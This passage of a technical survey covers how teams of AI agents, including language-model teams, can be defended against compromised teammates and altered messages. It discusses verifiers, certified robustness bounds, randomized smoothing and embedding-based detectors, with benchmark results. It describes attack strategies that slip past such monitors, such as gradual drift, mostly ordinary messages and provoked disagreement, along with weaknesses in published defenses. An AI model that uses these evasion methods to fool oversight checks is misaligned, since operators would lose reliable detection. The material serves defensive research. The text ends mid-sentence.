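A developer could instead train a language model on pairs of attacked and clean messages to predict the clean version word by word. At best, the model would learn how often honest agents write each possible message in a given situation. If 95% of the backups in its training data succeeded, the attacker's false report that the backup finished would also be the most probable honest message.

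Even the training pairs are uncertain. A developer might run the same agent with and without a malicious instruction and treat the output without it as the clean original, but an honest model may answer differently the next time, as the repeated runs by Ju and colleagues showed.

### When the repair makes things worse

A verifier that rewrites messages without other evidence has to rely on its own judgment. This can help on exam questions if the verifier can answer them correctly, but it also makes the messages less independent. If STAR corrects three agents' messages using the same verifier, all three may repeat the same mistake. STAR leaves these agents out of the final vote, but during the discussion the other agents may treat one model's claim as agreement among three sources.

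Rewriting can do harm, as tests of a simpler defense called Inspector show. Inspector is a language model instructed to find and rewrite messages that contain deliberate errors. When Zhou and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o and a malicious agent, accuracy on MMLU was 38.6%, compared with 70.2% for an undefended debate. The reason for the drop is unclear because they don't report how often Inspector changed correct answers. With GPT-3.5 on a fact-checking task, however, Inspector raised accuracy from 18.3% to 32.1%. In the STAR experiments, combining Inspector with a defense in which agents question each other's messages also improved accuracy in every setting.

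Like votes and medoids, filters can remove a correct minority view. Suppose three honest agents read a dashboard that wrongly shows the backup as successful, while a fourth reads the log and reports that it failed. GUARDIAN might give the fourth message the highest anomaly score because it differs from the rest. The system in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) looks for agents that depart from the central theme of the discussion, and could make the same mistake. A verifier that reads the other three reports might "correct" the fourth to match them. The team would then delete the database, even though no attacker had sent a message.

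### Tasks that still have a reference

The team can avoid guessing if a reliable record exists outside the message. In the database example, an agent could read the backup log and replace the false claim with the log entry. Other references may expose an error without showing the correct content.

| Message | Possible reference | What the reference can establish |
|---|---|---|
| "The backup finished." | Backup log | Whether the claim is true, and what happened instead |
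| "The tank is at 80 degrees." | A second sensor | Whether the value is far off, and an approximate replacement |
| "This code fixes the bug." | Automated tests | Whether the code fails a test, but not how to fix it |
| "The contract allows resale." | Text of the contract | Whether the quoted wording exists, but not always how to interpret it |
| "We should delay the launch." | Usually none | Individual facts behind the advice, but not the judgment itself |

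The attacker must not control the reference. If a compromised agent can edit the log or rewrite the tests, checking a message against them proves little. A second sensor helps only if the attacker hasn't tampered with it too. When a trustworthy record exists, receivers can often consult it directly and use the teammate's message only to find the right entry.

Messages altered in transit are easier to repair, because the honest sender can rewrite them. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) simulates how a message would affect the team before delivering it. It learns from normal runs and flags messages that cause unusually large reconstruction errors. If a flagged message came from outside the team, SAIGuard blocks it. If an attacker altered a message between two benign agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again.

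The new message may differ from the original, but it comes from an agent that has the relevant information. A new message doesn't help if the sender is compromised, because the sender can lie again. A large reconstruction error doesn't show whether the attacker controls the sender or only the channel. Comparing the received message with the copy in the sender's records would show whether someone altered it in transit.

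## Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing for text messages

A receiver can also leave suspicious messages as they are and make its decision less sensitive to them. If no small change to the input can alter the decision, it doesn't matter whether an attacker made one. Proving that the decision is this stable requires a way to measure the size of a change, and for text, how useful the proof is depends largely on the measure.

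### From a margin to a safe radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

distance(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

holds for every pair of inputs. The drone that averages four reported positions has a constant of 1 if distance means the largest change in any one report, because moving all four reports by 1 kilometer moves the average by 1 kilometer. If distance means the sum of the four changes, the constant is 1/4. A Lipschitz constant therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a distance. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define it, the condition makes sense for any set of inputs that has a distance, which can include texts.

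An agent that scores its possible actions can turn this into a safe radius. Let g(x) be the lead of the best action over a rival, and G the Lipschitz constant of that lead. The rival can't overtake as long as the change to the input is smaller than

g(x) / G

If "turn left" scores 7, "turn right" scores 4, and each kilometer of change in the reports can shrink this lead by at most 2, the decision to turn left is safe against changes of less than 1.5 kilometers. With several rival actions, the safe radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each rival.

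G is hard to find for a neural network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would shrink a lead of 3 to a radius of 0.003 even if the network is much smoother than the bound suggests. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to produce wide leads. Brau and colleagues stress that the resulting certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong decision stays wrong throughout the radius.

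The agent can compute the radius from the messages it received, without seeing the clean ones. If the clean messages lie within that radius, they would have led to the same decision. The calculation can't check whether they do, so this remains an assumption about the attacker.

### ERNIE: training for smoothness

ERNIE, the method in Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, makes reinforcement-learning policies smoother during training. For each observation o, it looks for the small perturbation δ that changes the policy's output most:

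R(o) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π(o + δ), π(o))

D measures how much the two outputs differ. The training algorithm takes a few steps toward the worst δ, then adjusts the policy to reduce R while increasing the reward.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that perturbations of size ε reduce a policy's total reward by at most 2Lε / (1 − γ)², where L limits how much the action probabilities change in total per unit of change in the observation, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the total reward lies between −100 and 100, while the bound equals 20,000 · Lε. The bound is therefore informative only if Lε is below 0.01, meaning a perturbation shifts less than half a percentage point of probability between actions. Their method, ERNIE, also doesn't compute L for the trained network, and its search can miss the worst perturbation, so it encourages smoothness but doesn't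 certify individual decisions.

In one experiment, four agents controlled traffic lights on a two-by-two grid. The researchers trained the agents under normal conditions, then changed the car speeds, traffic flows and road layout or added noise to the observations. Reward was more stable with ERNIE than without it. Training with random noise helped when the test also used random noise, but did poorly when car speeds changed. In a set of simple games, including a communication task, ERNIE matched or beat the standard algorithm under observation noise.

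ERNIE's mathematics also applies to messages, since they can be part of the observation. But an attack on messages is likely to differ from sensor noise, which usually changes many numbers a little. A compromised agent can change every number in its own message a lot and leave the rest of the observation alone. Sun and colleagues, who designed AME, point out that corrupting C messages of d numbers each can change C · d inputs. In their digit-recognition test, a message has 32 numbers and the attacker keeps each between −3 and 3. If honest numbers lie in the same range, a false message can be up to 6 · √32, or about 34, away from the honest one. Training a policy to withstand shifts of 0.1 gives little protection against changes that large.

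ERNIE has a second version for agents that behave unexpectedly. It trains the team's estimate of future reward to stay stable when a few agents change their actions, and it measures the size of a change by the number of agents whose actions differ. In the traffic test, this version earned a higher reward than two alternatives when an adversary altered a randomly chosen agent's action 3% or 5% of the time.

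A developer could measure the distance between two sets of messages the same way, by counting the senders whose messages differ. This distance works for text and gives a Lipschitz bound for voting. When AME votes over pairs drawn from nine messages, each message appears in 8 of the 36 pairs, so changing one message changes at most 8 votes and shifts the lead by at most 16. The lead's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 16, whatever the message contains. A language model that reads all nine messages in one prompt has no such limit, since a single message may reverse its decision.

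### Certifying the messages directly

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CroMAC, which certifies decisions against small changes to messages by tracking the range of values that each layer of a network could produce. The attacker can alter every message, but can't change any number in a message by more than ε.

For example, suppose an agent receives the numbers 4 and 6, and ε is 1. The original numbers then lie between 3 and 5 and between 5 and 7. If the value of advancing is twice the first number minus the second plus 3, the agent calculates 5, but the true value could be anything from 2 to 8. If waiting is worth 1, advancing is certainly better. If waiting is worth 4, the agent can't be sure which is better, and it would wait if it chose the action with the highest guaranteed minimum.

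During training, the full CroMAC method encodes the true state of the environment as a vector, perturbs that vector and bounds the resulting action values. Another part of the network merges the incoming messages into a vector that should resemble the one for the state. After training, the agent has only the merged messages, so the strength of the guarantee depends partly on how closely the two vectors match, which training encourages but doesn't ensure.

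Yuan and colleagues criticize defenses such as AME for assuming that only some messages are corrupt. They also write that the problem becomes trivial if an attacker can alter messages without limit. That is true if the attacker can do this to every message, but AME can handle unlimited changes to two messages out of nine. CroMAC's limit on the size of each change suits a noisy radio link that distorts every message slightly, while AME's limit on the number of corrupt messages suits a hacked teammate.

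The same calculation is difficult to apply to text. If a program represents each character as a vector and tracks the range of every coordinate, and an attacker may replace any character at any position, those ranges have to cover every sentence of the same length. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) notes that earlier methods avoid this problem by allowing only replacements from a short list of synonyms. An attacker who reverses a message's meaning is unlikely to use only synonyms.

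### Smoothing a decision with random noise

Randomized smoothing can give a radius to almost any decision rule, even if nobody knows how the rule works inside. The agent adds random noise to its input and records the resulting action, repeats this many times, and takes the most common action. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the decision is safe against any shift shorter than

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

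Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common action, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

If p_A is 0.9, p_B is 0.1 and σ is 1, then the radius R is 1.28. An attack moves the center of the cloud of noisy inputs, but the old and new clouds still overlap. At worst, a shift of length 1 can reduce the winner's share from 90% to 61% and raise the runner-up's from 10% to 39%. A shift of length 1.28 could bring both to 50%. More noise gives a larger radius only if the agent still acts consistently on the noisier inputs.

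The agent also has to estimate p_A from a finite number of runs. If 100 runs all give the same action, it can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With only ten runs that all agree, the lower bound at the same confidence falls to 50.1% and the radius to about 0.003σ. A small network can easily run hundreds of times per decision, but a language model needs a separate call for each run.

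*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to a team's observations. Each agent has its own radius, and the team's radius is the smallest of these. If four agents have radii of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the joint action is safe only against shifts of up to 0.2 in each observation.

As with AME's random draws, small chances of error add up. A team of four that acts for 200 steps needs 800 certificates, and if each fails with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 80%. Mu and colleagues limit the expected share of false certificates among those issued, which is less strict than requiring every certificate to hold. They also take into account how much each agent matters to the team's reward. Agents that fail the statistical test receive no certificate, and the team's radius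 covers only the others.

The researchers tested teams of two and four agents and certified robustness to changes in observations, not messages. The theorem would still apply if the observation included messages, but R would limit the Euclidean norm of all the changes combined. With eight messages of 32 numbers each and R = 1.28, an attacker could change one number by 1.28 or all 256 numbers by 0.08 each.

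### Language models that exchange numbers

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, apply the method to teams of language models. In their first simulation, ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents form a ring and communicate only with their neighbors. Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1 and keeps updating it. The goal is for all ten to reach the same number.

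The software adds Gaussian noise to an agent's own number and those its neighbors reported, then prompts the model for an updated number. It repeats this with fresh noise, discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest. Before using a neighbor's number, the software also queries that neighbor several times with slightly different inputs. If the first few answers vary a lot, it collects more samples.

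Malicious agents shifted the normal agents' final numbers by an average of 0.125 without the defense and 0.013 with smoothing, a reduction of about 90%. In a second simulation, ten drones flew in formation through a three-dimensional airspace. False position reports broke up the formation when there was no smoothing, but with smoothing the drones flew almost as they did without attackers.

These results are encouraging, but they come from tests against particular attacks and are not certified radii. The theorem uses the Gaussian formula above, so its radius covers the total shift in the numbers an agent reads. That may include changing a report from 0.52 to 0.55, but the theorem doesn't cover adding "your other neighbor is broken, so ignore it", because that isn't a shift in a number.

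The guarantee therefore applies to numbers reported through text. A developer could preserve it by having software extract the number from each message and discard everything else, so that no model reads the sender's words. Unlike AME's theorem, this guarantee holds even for a model that answers partly at random, because it depends only on the probabilities of the answers.

Hu and colleagues assume that a malicious agent's number stays within a fixed distance of the true one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a lie can change a number by at most 1, so a radius above 1 would cover anything a neighbor could report. But if p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, a radius of 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.78, which would obscure most of the information in numbers between 0 and 1.

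The theorem also does not cover the algorithm's output. It divides the possible answers into regions and shows that the most likely region stays the same, but the algorithm outputs a trimmed average. If six of ten answers are 0.2 and four are 0.9, the average after dropping one from each end is about 0.46, which may be in a region that contains none of the answers. A plain average of answers between 0 and 1 does have a bound, since a shift of length s can move its expected value by at most about 0.4 · s/σ, but the trimmed average would need its own proof.

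The argument for the whole network is weaker still. Hu and colleagues estimate that each agent passes on a fraction 1 − Φ(r/σ) of an attack, where r is the agent's certified radius, so attacks fade as they spread. But the formula gives one half when the radius is zero, which would mean that an agent with no certificate removes half of every attack. Repeated questions don't reliably expose a compromised agent either, because it can give the same false number every time.

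### Counting edits instead of measuring shifts

Distances can be defined between texts even though the messages are not numeric. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use it in LipsLev, which computes a Lipschitz constant for text classifiers. If each edit can change the winning label's lead by at most G, the safe radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down. With a lead of 2.7 and a G of 1, the label is safe against any two edits.

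LipsLev covers convolutional networks that read one character at a time. Such a network slides a window over the text, adds up the results and scores each label. The bound on G multiplies three factors: the largest difference that changing one character can make to the network's input, how much the windows can amplify that difference, and the difference between the final weights for two labels. If the window is ten characters wide, each character appears in ten windows, so the bound adds its effects on all ten. For deeper networks, LipsLev multiplies the factors for all the layers.

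Ordinary training gives Lipschitz constants that are far too large for certification. On sentences from film reviews, a normally trained network was 87% accurate but had a constant of 129, and LipsLev certified none of its answers. A network restricted to a constant of 1 was 67% accurate, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label, and LipsLev certified correct answers for 7% of the sentences.

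LipsLev worked better on news articles. The best network sorted 74.8% of them into the right topic, and LipsLev certified 38.8% as both correct and safe against any one edit, and 13.9% against any two. An exhaustive search of single edits showed that 62.1% were safe, so the bound misses many robust answers. But LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second to check an article, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive search.

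Shorter texts were harder to certify. News articles certified for one edit averaged 259 characters, while the others averaged 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character usually matters less in a longer text. Messages between agents can be much shorter than a news article.

LipsLev doesn't extend to modern language models, which are transformer networks. Their input is split into tokens, and changing one character can alter how a word is split. They also use attention, which weights each token according to the other tokens, and this makes the output's sensitivity to input changes unbounded. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

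If a model's scores lie between 0 and 1, using edit distance guarantees a finite G, but that guarantee alone gives a radius of zero. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, and one edit can change the lead by at most 2, so G can always be set to 2. The lead is at most 1, so dividing it by 2 and rounding down gives zero.

### Hiding tokens

A vote over shortened texts needs no Lipschitz constant for the language model. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* introduces Certified Semantic Smoothing, which applies AME's idea to the tokens of one prompt. It always keeps the fixed instructions, hides a random selection of the user's tokens and has the model decide whether to refuse the request. The radius is the number of tokens an attacker can replace without changing the result.

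The same calculation applies to tokens as to messages. If a text has 20 tokens and each sample keeps five, a replaced token appears in a quarter of the samples. The winning answer must then lead by more than 50 percentage points, for example 76% to 24%. Two replaced tokens affect 45% of the samples and require a lead of more than 89 points. Three affect 60%, so no lead is large enough.

Keeping fewer tokens increases the possible radius but gives the model less text to read. The researchers train the model on incomplete prompts to reduce this problem, and recommend keeping 70% of the tokens. However, their theorem states a weaker condition than their proof derives. When 70% of the tokens are kept, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the samples, which is enough to win the vote if the attacker controls the model's answer in each of them. The proof therefore can't certify even one replaced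 token at that setting, and the published radii are too large.

The proof also compares texts position by position, so inserting a word near the beginning shifts every later word and counts as many replacements. A harmless rewording can therefore exceed the radius as easily as an attack.

### Route A or Route B

A delivery agent choosing between two roads might receive the message "Route A is open." The following table compares other messages with it, ignoring the final period.

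| Message | Character edits | Words changed | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Route B is open" | 1 | 1 | Recommends the other road |
| "Route A isn't open" | 3 | 1 | Opposite meaning |
| "Route A is closed" | 4 | 1 | Opposite meaning |
| "Route A is clear" | 4 | 1 | Same meaning |
| "Route A isn't blocked" | 8 | 2 | Same meaning |

"Closed" and "clear" are equally far from "open" by either count. A radius large enough to include the honest paraphrase, which is eight edits away, would also include all three messages that change the advice.

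A better model can't fix this, because an agent that reads correctly takes Route A after the first message and Route B after "Route B is open." The two messages are one edit apart, so neither decision can have a certified radius of one edit. Only an agent that ignores the changed letter, or has other evidence that outweighs it, could get that certificate. In general, the certified radius of a correct decision must be smaller than the distance to the nearest message that should change it.

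Bukharin and colleagues encounter a similar problem with environments that aren't smooth. They argue that the best policy in such an environment may be fragile, and that a smoother policy can do better when observations are noisy. This is reasonable for a traffic light that reacts to the number of waiting cars, because one car more or less hardly matters. But when a single letter in a message identifies a road, a policy that ignores the letter ignores the message.

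Hiding words doesn't help here either. If each sample keeps one of the four words, only one sample in four contains "A". The other three contain only "Route", "is" or "open", so the agent can't use them to work out where to go.

The team can choose words that are harder to confuse. "Route Alpha is open" and "Route Bravo is open" are five character edits apart. If these are the only two permitted messages, a program that picks the one closer to what it received will be right after any two edits. Radio operators use spelling alphabets for the same reason. This protects a message from minor damage, but a compromised agent can still send "Bravo" when the open route is Alpha.

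### Measuring distance inside the model

Another response is to let the model determine which texts are close. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, point out that whether "I am happy" and "I am sad" are close depends on the task, because they have the same sentence structure but express opposite feelings.

Knowledge continuity measures the distance between the vectors that two texts produce in one of the model's hidden layers. It then divides the change in loss, a score for how wrong the model's answer is, by this distance. The model is knowledge continuous if this ratio is small on average. The approach doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for attention, so it can apply to transformers.

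In its simplest form, the theorem concerns inputs within a hidden distance δ of a reference set. The probability that such an input has an expected change in loss greater than η is at most εδ/η, where ε is an upper bound on the average ratio. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, the probability is at most 10%.

That probability applies to inputs drawn from the data distribution, but an attacker can search for one of the exceptions. Sun, Ma and colleagues deliberately give unusual inputs little weight, because a worst-case rule would have to cover meaningless strings and regions of the hidden layer that no text can reach. The guarantee is therefore useful for describing normal performance, but an attack message may be one of the unusual inputs that count for little.

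Training for knowledge continuity still helped against known attacks. It raised GPT-2's accuracy from 63.9% to 87.8% on film reviews in which an attack program had replaced words, and it slightly raised accuracy without an attack. These results support it as a training method, but its guarantee still holds only on average, not in the worst case.

### Which attackers the radii cover

Each radius implies a particular kind of attacker, who may differ considerably from the one a team of language models has to face.

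| Method | Limit on the change | Who fits the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CroMAC | Every number may shift by up to ε | A noisy channel, or an interceptor who makes small changes everywhere |
| Gaussian smoothing | The combined shift of all numbers stays below R | The same attackers, with one budget for the whole input |
| Smoothing by Hu and colleagues | The reported numbers stay close to the true ones | A malicious teammate or interceptor who tells only small numerical lies |
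| LipsLev | A few characters change | Typing errors, or an interceptor who can make only a few edits |
| Token ablation | A few tokens change | Someone who controls a few words of an otherwise honest text |
| Knowledge continuity | Inputs follow the normal data distribution | Ordinary variation, but no attacker who chooses the text |

The interceptor that He and colleagues built writes new messages, so its changes can easily exceed any of the worst-case limits. Checking a digital signature would detect even a one-character change in transit. For text, small-radius certificates are therefore most useful against accidental errors and attackers who can insert only a few words.

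A compromised agent's message has no honest original to measure from, so a radius around it shows only how much the message could change without changing the decision. Suppose the agent writes, "Route B is open. I drove it ten minutes ago, and Route A is under water." This lie may give Route B a much larger lead than an honest "Route A looks open" would give Route A. The lie would then receive the stronger certificate, because the radius grows with the lead.

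## Semantic similarity as a substitute distance

"Route A is open" is fewer character edits from "Route B is open" than from "Route A is clear". A distance between meanings should put it closer to "Route A is clear", and most defenses for language-model teams use embeddings in the hope of getting such a distance.

### What the distance has to do

A distance that replaces ‖m′ − m‖ in a guarantee about text must stay small when someone rewords a message and grow when the advised action changes. Ideally, every harmless rewording would fall below some threshold and every change of advice above it.

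Whether a change to a message matters depends on the receiver's task. "The tank is at 80 degrees" and "The tank is at 82 degrees" call for the same action if the safety limit is 100, but not if it is 81. A general embedding model gives the same distance between the two messages in both cases, so no single threshold can suit both.

Some proofs also need the distance to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. PRA-RAG's bound, for example, adds two angles. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, points out that cosine distance violates this rule, while the angle itself and the straight-line distance between vectors of length 1 both obey it. Turning a vector by 90 degrees moves it a cosine distance of 1, but the same turn made in 90 one-degree steps of 0.00015 each adds up to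 only 0.014.

This makes a Lipschitz bound in cosine distance useless. If a detector's score could change by at most K times the cosine distance, it could change by at most 0.014K over those 90 steps. Finer steps shrink this limit toward zero, so only a constant score meets the condition everywhere. A proof should use the angle or the straight-line distance instead.

### Four pairs of texts

Replacing cosine distance with the angle restores the triangle inequality but never changes which of two texts is closer, because the angle always increases with cosine distance. The published examples below show why this matters. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares a headline about polar bears with a paraphrase and with its negation; the values shown are for the model bge-large-en-v1.5. The clinical pair comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias,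 2026), and the volumes come from *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026). The last column gives the verdict a reliable judge should reach, not a measured score.

| Pair | Cosine distance | Angle | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" / "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" | 0.11 | 27° | No |
| "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" / its negation | 0.06 | 20° | Yes, unless "may not" only expresses doubt |
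| "Withhold the study drug…" / "Administer the study drug…" | 0.04 | 16° | Yes |
| "2.5 liters" / "7.5 liters" | Smaller than between "2.5 liters" and "3 liters" | Likewise | Yes, if both describe the same tank |

Distances from different models aren't comparable, but both polar bear rows come from the same model, and the negation is closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase is. Of the nine models Cao tried on these sentences, the negation was closer in eight and tied with the paraphrase in one.

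The last column looks far better suited to messages that recommend actions. Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But their scores aren't distances. Entailment isn't symmetric, since "The pump is off and the valve is closed" implies "The pump is off", but not the other way around. Contradiction scores violate the triangle inequality. "The backup finished" doesn't contradict "The server is in Oslo", which doesn't contradict "The backup failed", so two steps of length zero lead from a claim to its opposite. A Lipschitz bound therefore can't use contradictions, but ReliabilityRAG can base a proof on them because it uses a different argument.

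Entailment models also make mistakes. Frias tested one as a detector of harmful edits and measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful edit as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The model scored 0.83 on one set of texts but only 0.53 on a second set, written separately, where guessing would give 0.5.

### Negation and numbers

Cao tested eight general-purpose embedding models on sentences with near-perfect paraphrases. On average, the models placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77% of cases. When people had rated the paraphrase as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time. Reversals can be especially hard to detect in long messages. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding two harmless words to a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original,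 while negating it gave 0.98.

The embeddings contain some information about negation, and Cao's remedy uses it by giving more weight to the dimensions that best distinguish paraphrases from negations. On a harder test with three options, which mixes negations with antonyms, 200 training examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%, and the best model reached 87%. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) improves results by training the embedding model itself on negated and hedged sentences. These gains are useful for a search engine, but an attacker can look for the reversals of meaning that a model still misses.

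Numbers are even harder for embedding models. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) embedded questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and pairs of answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. Across 13 models, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model scored 74% on decimals such as 0.8. Opitz and Michail tested 24 models on weights, lengths, volumes and times, and found that similarity often reflects shared digits more than numerical size. Larger and newer models weren't clearly better, and learning new weights for the embedding dimensions helped little.

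A newer benchmark confirms how little reversing a claim can change a text's embedding. For *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reverse one claim in each of about 63,000 document copies. When the edit affected less than 2% of the text, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original above the edited copy in 58% of cases, compared with 84% for BM25, an older method that matches words. The searches were for a topic, so there was no obvious reason for a search tool to rank the original higher. The size of the gap between the two scores is therefore more informative, and for the embedding model it was typically about 0.01.

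Frias audited a check that a working agent system used to compare instructions with rewritten versions. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. None of 56 edits that changed the meaning triggered it, because all scored between 0.83 and 0.9997. Changing "must" to "should" or altering a quantity was even harder to detect than negation. A stricter threshold would not have fixed the check, because faithful rewrites scored in an overlapping range, between 0.87 and 0.99.

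But Frias also found that typical tests exaggerate the problem. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while a full paraphrase replaces most of the words. In Frias's material, a natural reversal and its original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, compared with about 6% for a full paraphrase. When reversals and paraphrases had equal overlap, the two best embedding setups distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. This suggests that good embeddings capture more than wording, although the study had only ten pairs per condition and the audited system's own model stayed near chance. A defender can't count on equal overlap, though, because the attacker chooses the edits.

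### Why a smooth detector accepts near neighbors

Zhang and colleagues consider a detector that gives each message embedding h a score s(h) and accepts the message if s(h) ≥ 0. They prove that if every benign embedding scores at least γ (the margin) and s has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, the detector must accept every message whose embedding is within γ/L of a benign one.

To see why, let b be a benign embedding and h a malicious one at most γ/L away. The score at b is at least γ, and on the way to h it can fall by at most L times the distance, so

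s(h) ≥ s(b) − L · ‖h − b‖ ≥ γ − L · (γ/L) = 0

With a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 5, the detector accepts everything within 0.4 of any benign message, whatever it advises.

The same division gave the radius within which a policy's decisions are protected. A detector can't raise an alarm about a small change within its radius, even if that change turns "withhold" into "administer".

A developer can shrink the zone with a smaller margin or a steeper score, but the detector will then wrongly flag more honest messages that are harmlessly unusual. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on crude attacks tends to enlarge the zone. If the malicious examples lie far from the benign ones, a detector can separate them without learning a tight boundary around the benign messages.

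The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular detector fails, because Zhang and colleagues don't measure γ or L for a real one. The zone could be small. In one of their attacks, the malicious messages had an average cosine distance of 0.156 from benign messages, which is a straight-line distance of about 0.56 between vectors of length 1. If the nearest benign message is that far away, a detector with a margin of 1 can reject the malicious message once L exceeds 1.8, and neural networks are often steeper than that. Real detectors also flag some benign messages, so not every benign message clears the margin. But if the embeddings of benign and malicious messages overlap, no score can separate them, however steep it is.

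### G-Safeguard and attacks that stay close

Zhang and colleagues tested GUARDIAN and G-Safeguard, two defenses that rely on embeddings. GUARDIAN removes the agent whose messages are hardest to reconstruct, while G-Safeguard learns from labeled examples of attacks. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the team as a graph in which agents are nodes and communication channels are links. After each round, an embedding model turns the messages into vectors for the nodes and links. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using those of its neighbors, and a classifier estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so their messages reach no other agents in the next round.

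Wang and colleagues reported large gains from G-Safeguard against attackers who openly pushed false claims. In randomly connected teams of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, it cut the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds from 76% to 32%. A version trained on teams of eight cut this share from 23% to 2% in a team of 80. G-Safeguard was less reliable when the false information came through the agents' tools. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, results under that attack were worse with the defense than without it in all four network shapes.

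The three attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed are less obvious. In the first, the attacker moves toward a false answer gradually over several rounds. In the second, only a short part of an otherwise ordinary message is harmful. In the third, the attacker provokes disagreement among the honest agents, which spreads out their embeddings and makes an outlier harder to find. The table gives average cosine distances for Llama-3.1-8B agents answering MMLU exam questions, with a conventional, obvious attack for comparison.

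| Attack | Attacker to benign agents | Between benign agents who agree | Between benign agents who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.236 | 0.114 | 0.198 |
| Gradual | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| Mostly ordinary | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.162 |
| Provoked disagreement | 0.205 | 0.109 | 0.239 |

In the mostly ordinary attack, the attacker was on average slightly closer to the benign agents than benign agents with different answers were to each other. A cutoff that excludes a typical attacker would therefore also exclude a typical honest dissenter. A detector might still catch individual messages, but the accuracy figures show that this often wasn't enough. The last column is for Zhang and colleagues' own defense, which uses the model's confidence in its words.

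| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Mostly ordinary | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Provoked disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

G-Safeguard helped against two of the three quiet attacks, but against the mostly ordinary one the team would have done better with no defense. GUARDIAN made the team do worse against all three. A likely reason is that removing an honest agent by mistake gives the attacker a larger share of the discussion.

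The pattern varied across models and tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks and averaged the results over the quiet attacks. G-Safeguard did worse than having no defense in three of the nine model-benchmark combinations, and GUARDIAN did worse in seven. But on math problems with Qwen3-4B, G-Safeguard raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, and GUARDIAN to 87%. G-Safeguard learns from examples, so training it on the quiet attacks would be a fairer test, but they don't report results for that.

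Detection also gets harder as a discussion continues, because benign agents repeat parts of what the attacker wrote. Zhang and colleagues measured how well embeddings distinguished compromised agents from benign ones, apparently on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Between the first and third rounds, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.50 for the quiet attacks, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 for the obvious attack.

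The detection signal weakens sooner in denser networks. When each possible link had a 10% chance of existing, the signal stayed above the researchers' threshold until the third round, and the attack succeeded in 16% of cases. When every agent was linked to every other, the signal was below the threshold in the first round, and the attack succeeded in 48% of cases. Extra links also let the attacker reach more agents directly, so the weaker signal may not be the main cause of the higher success rate.

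### Token-level confidence

Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses information that embeddings discard. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability p to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p · log p

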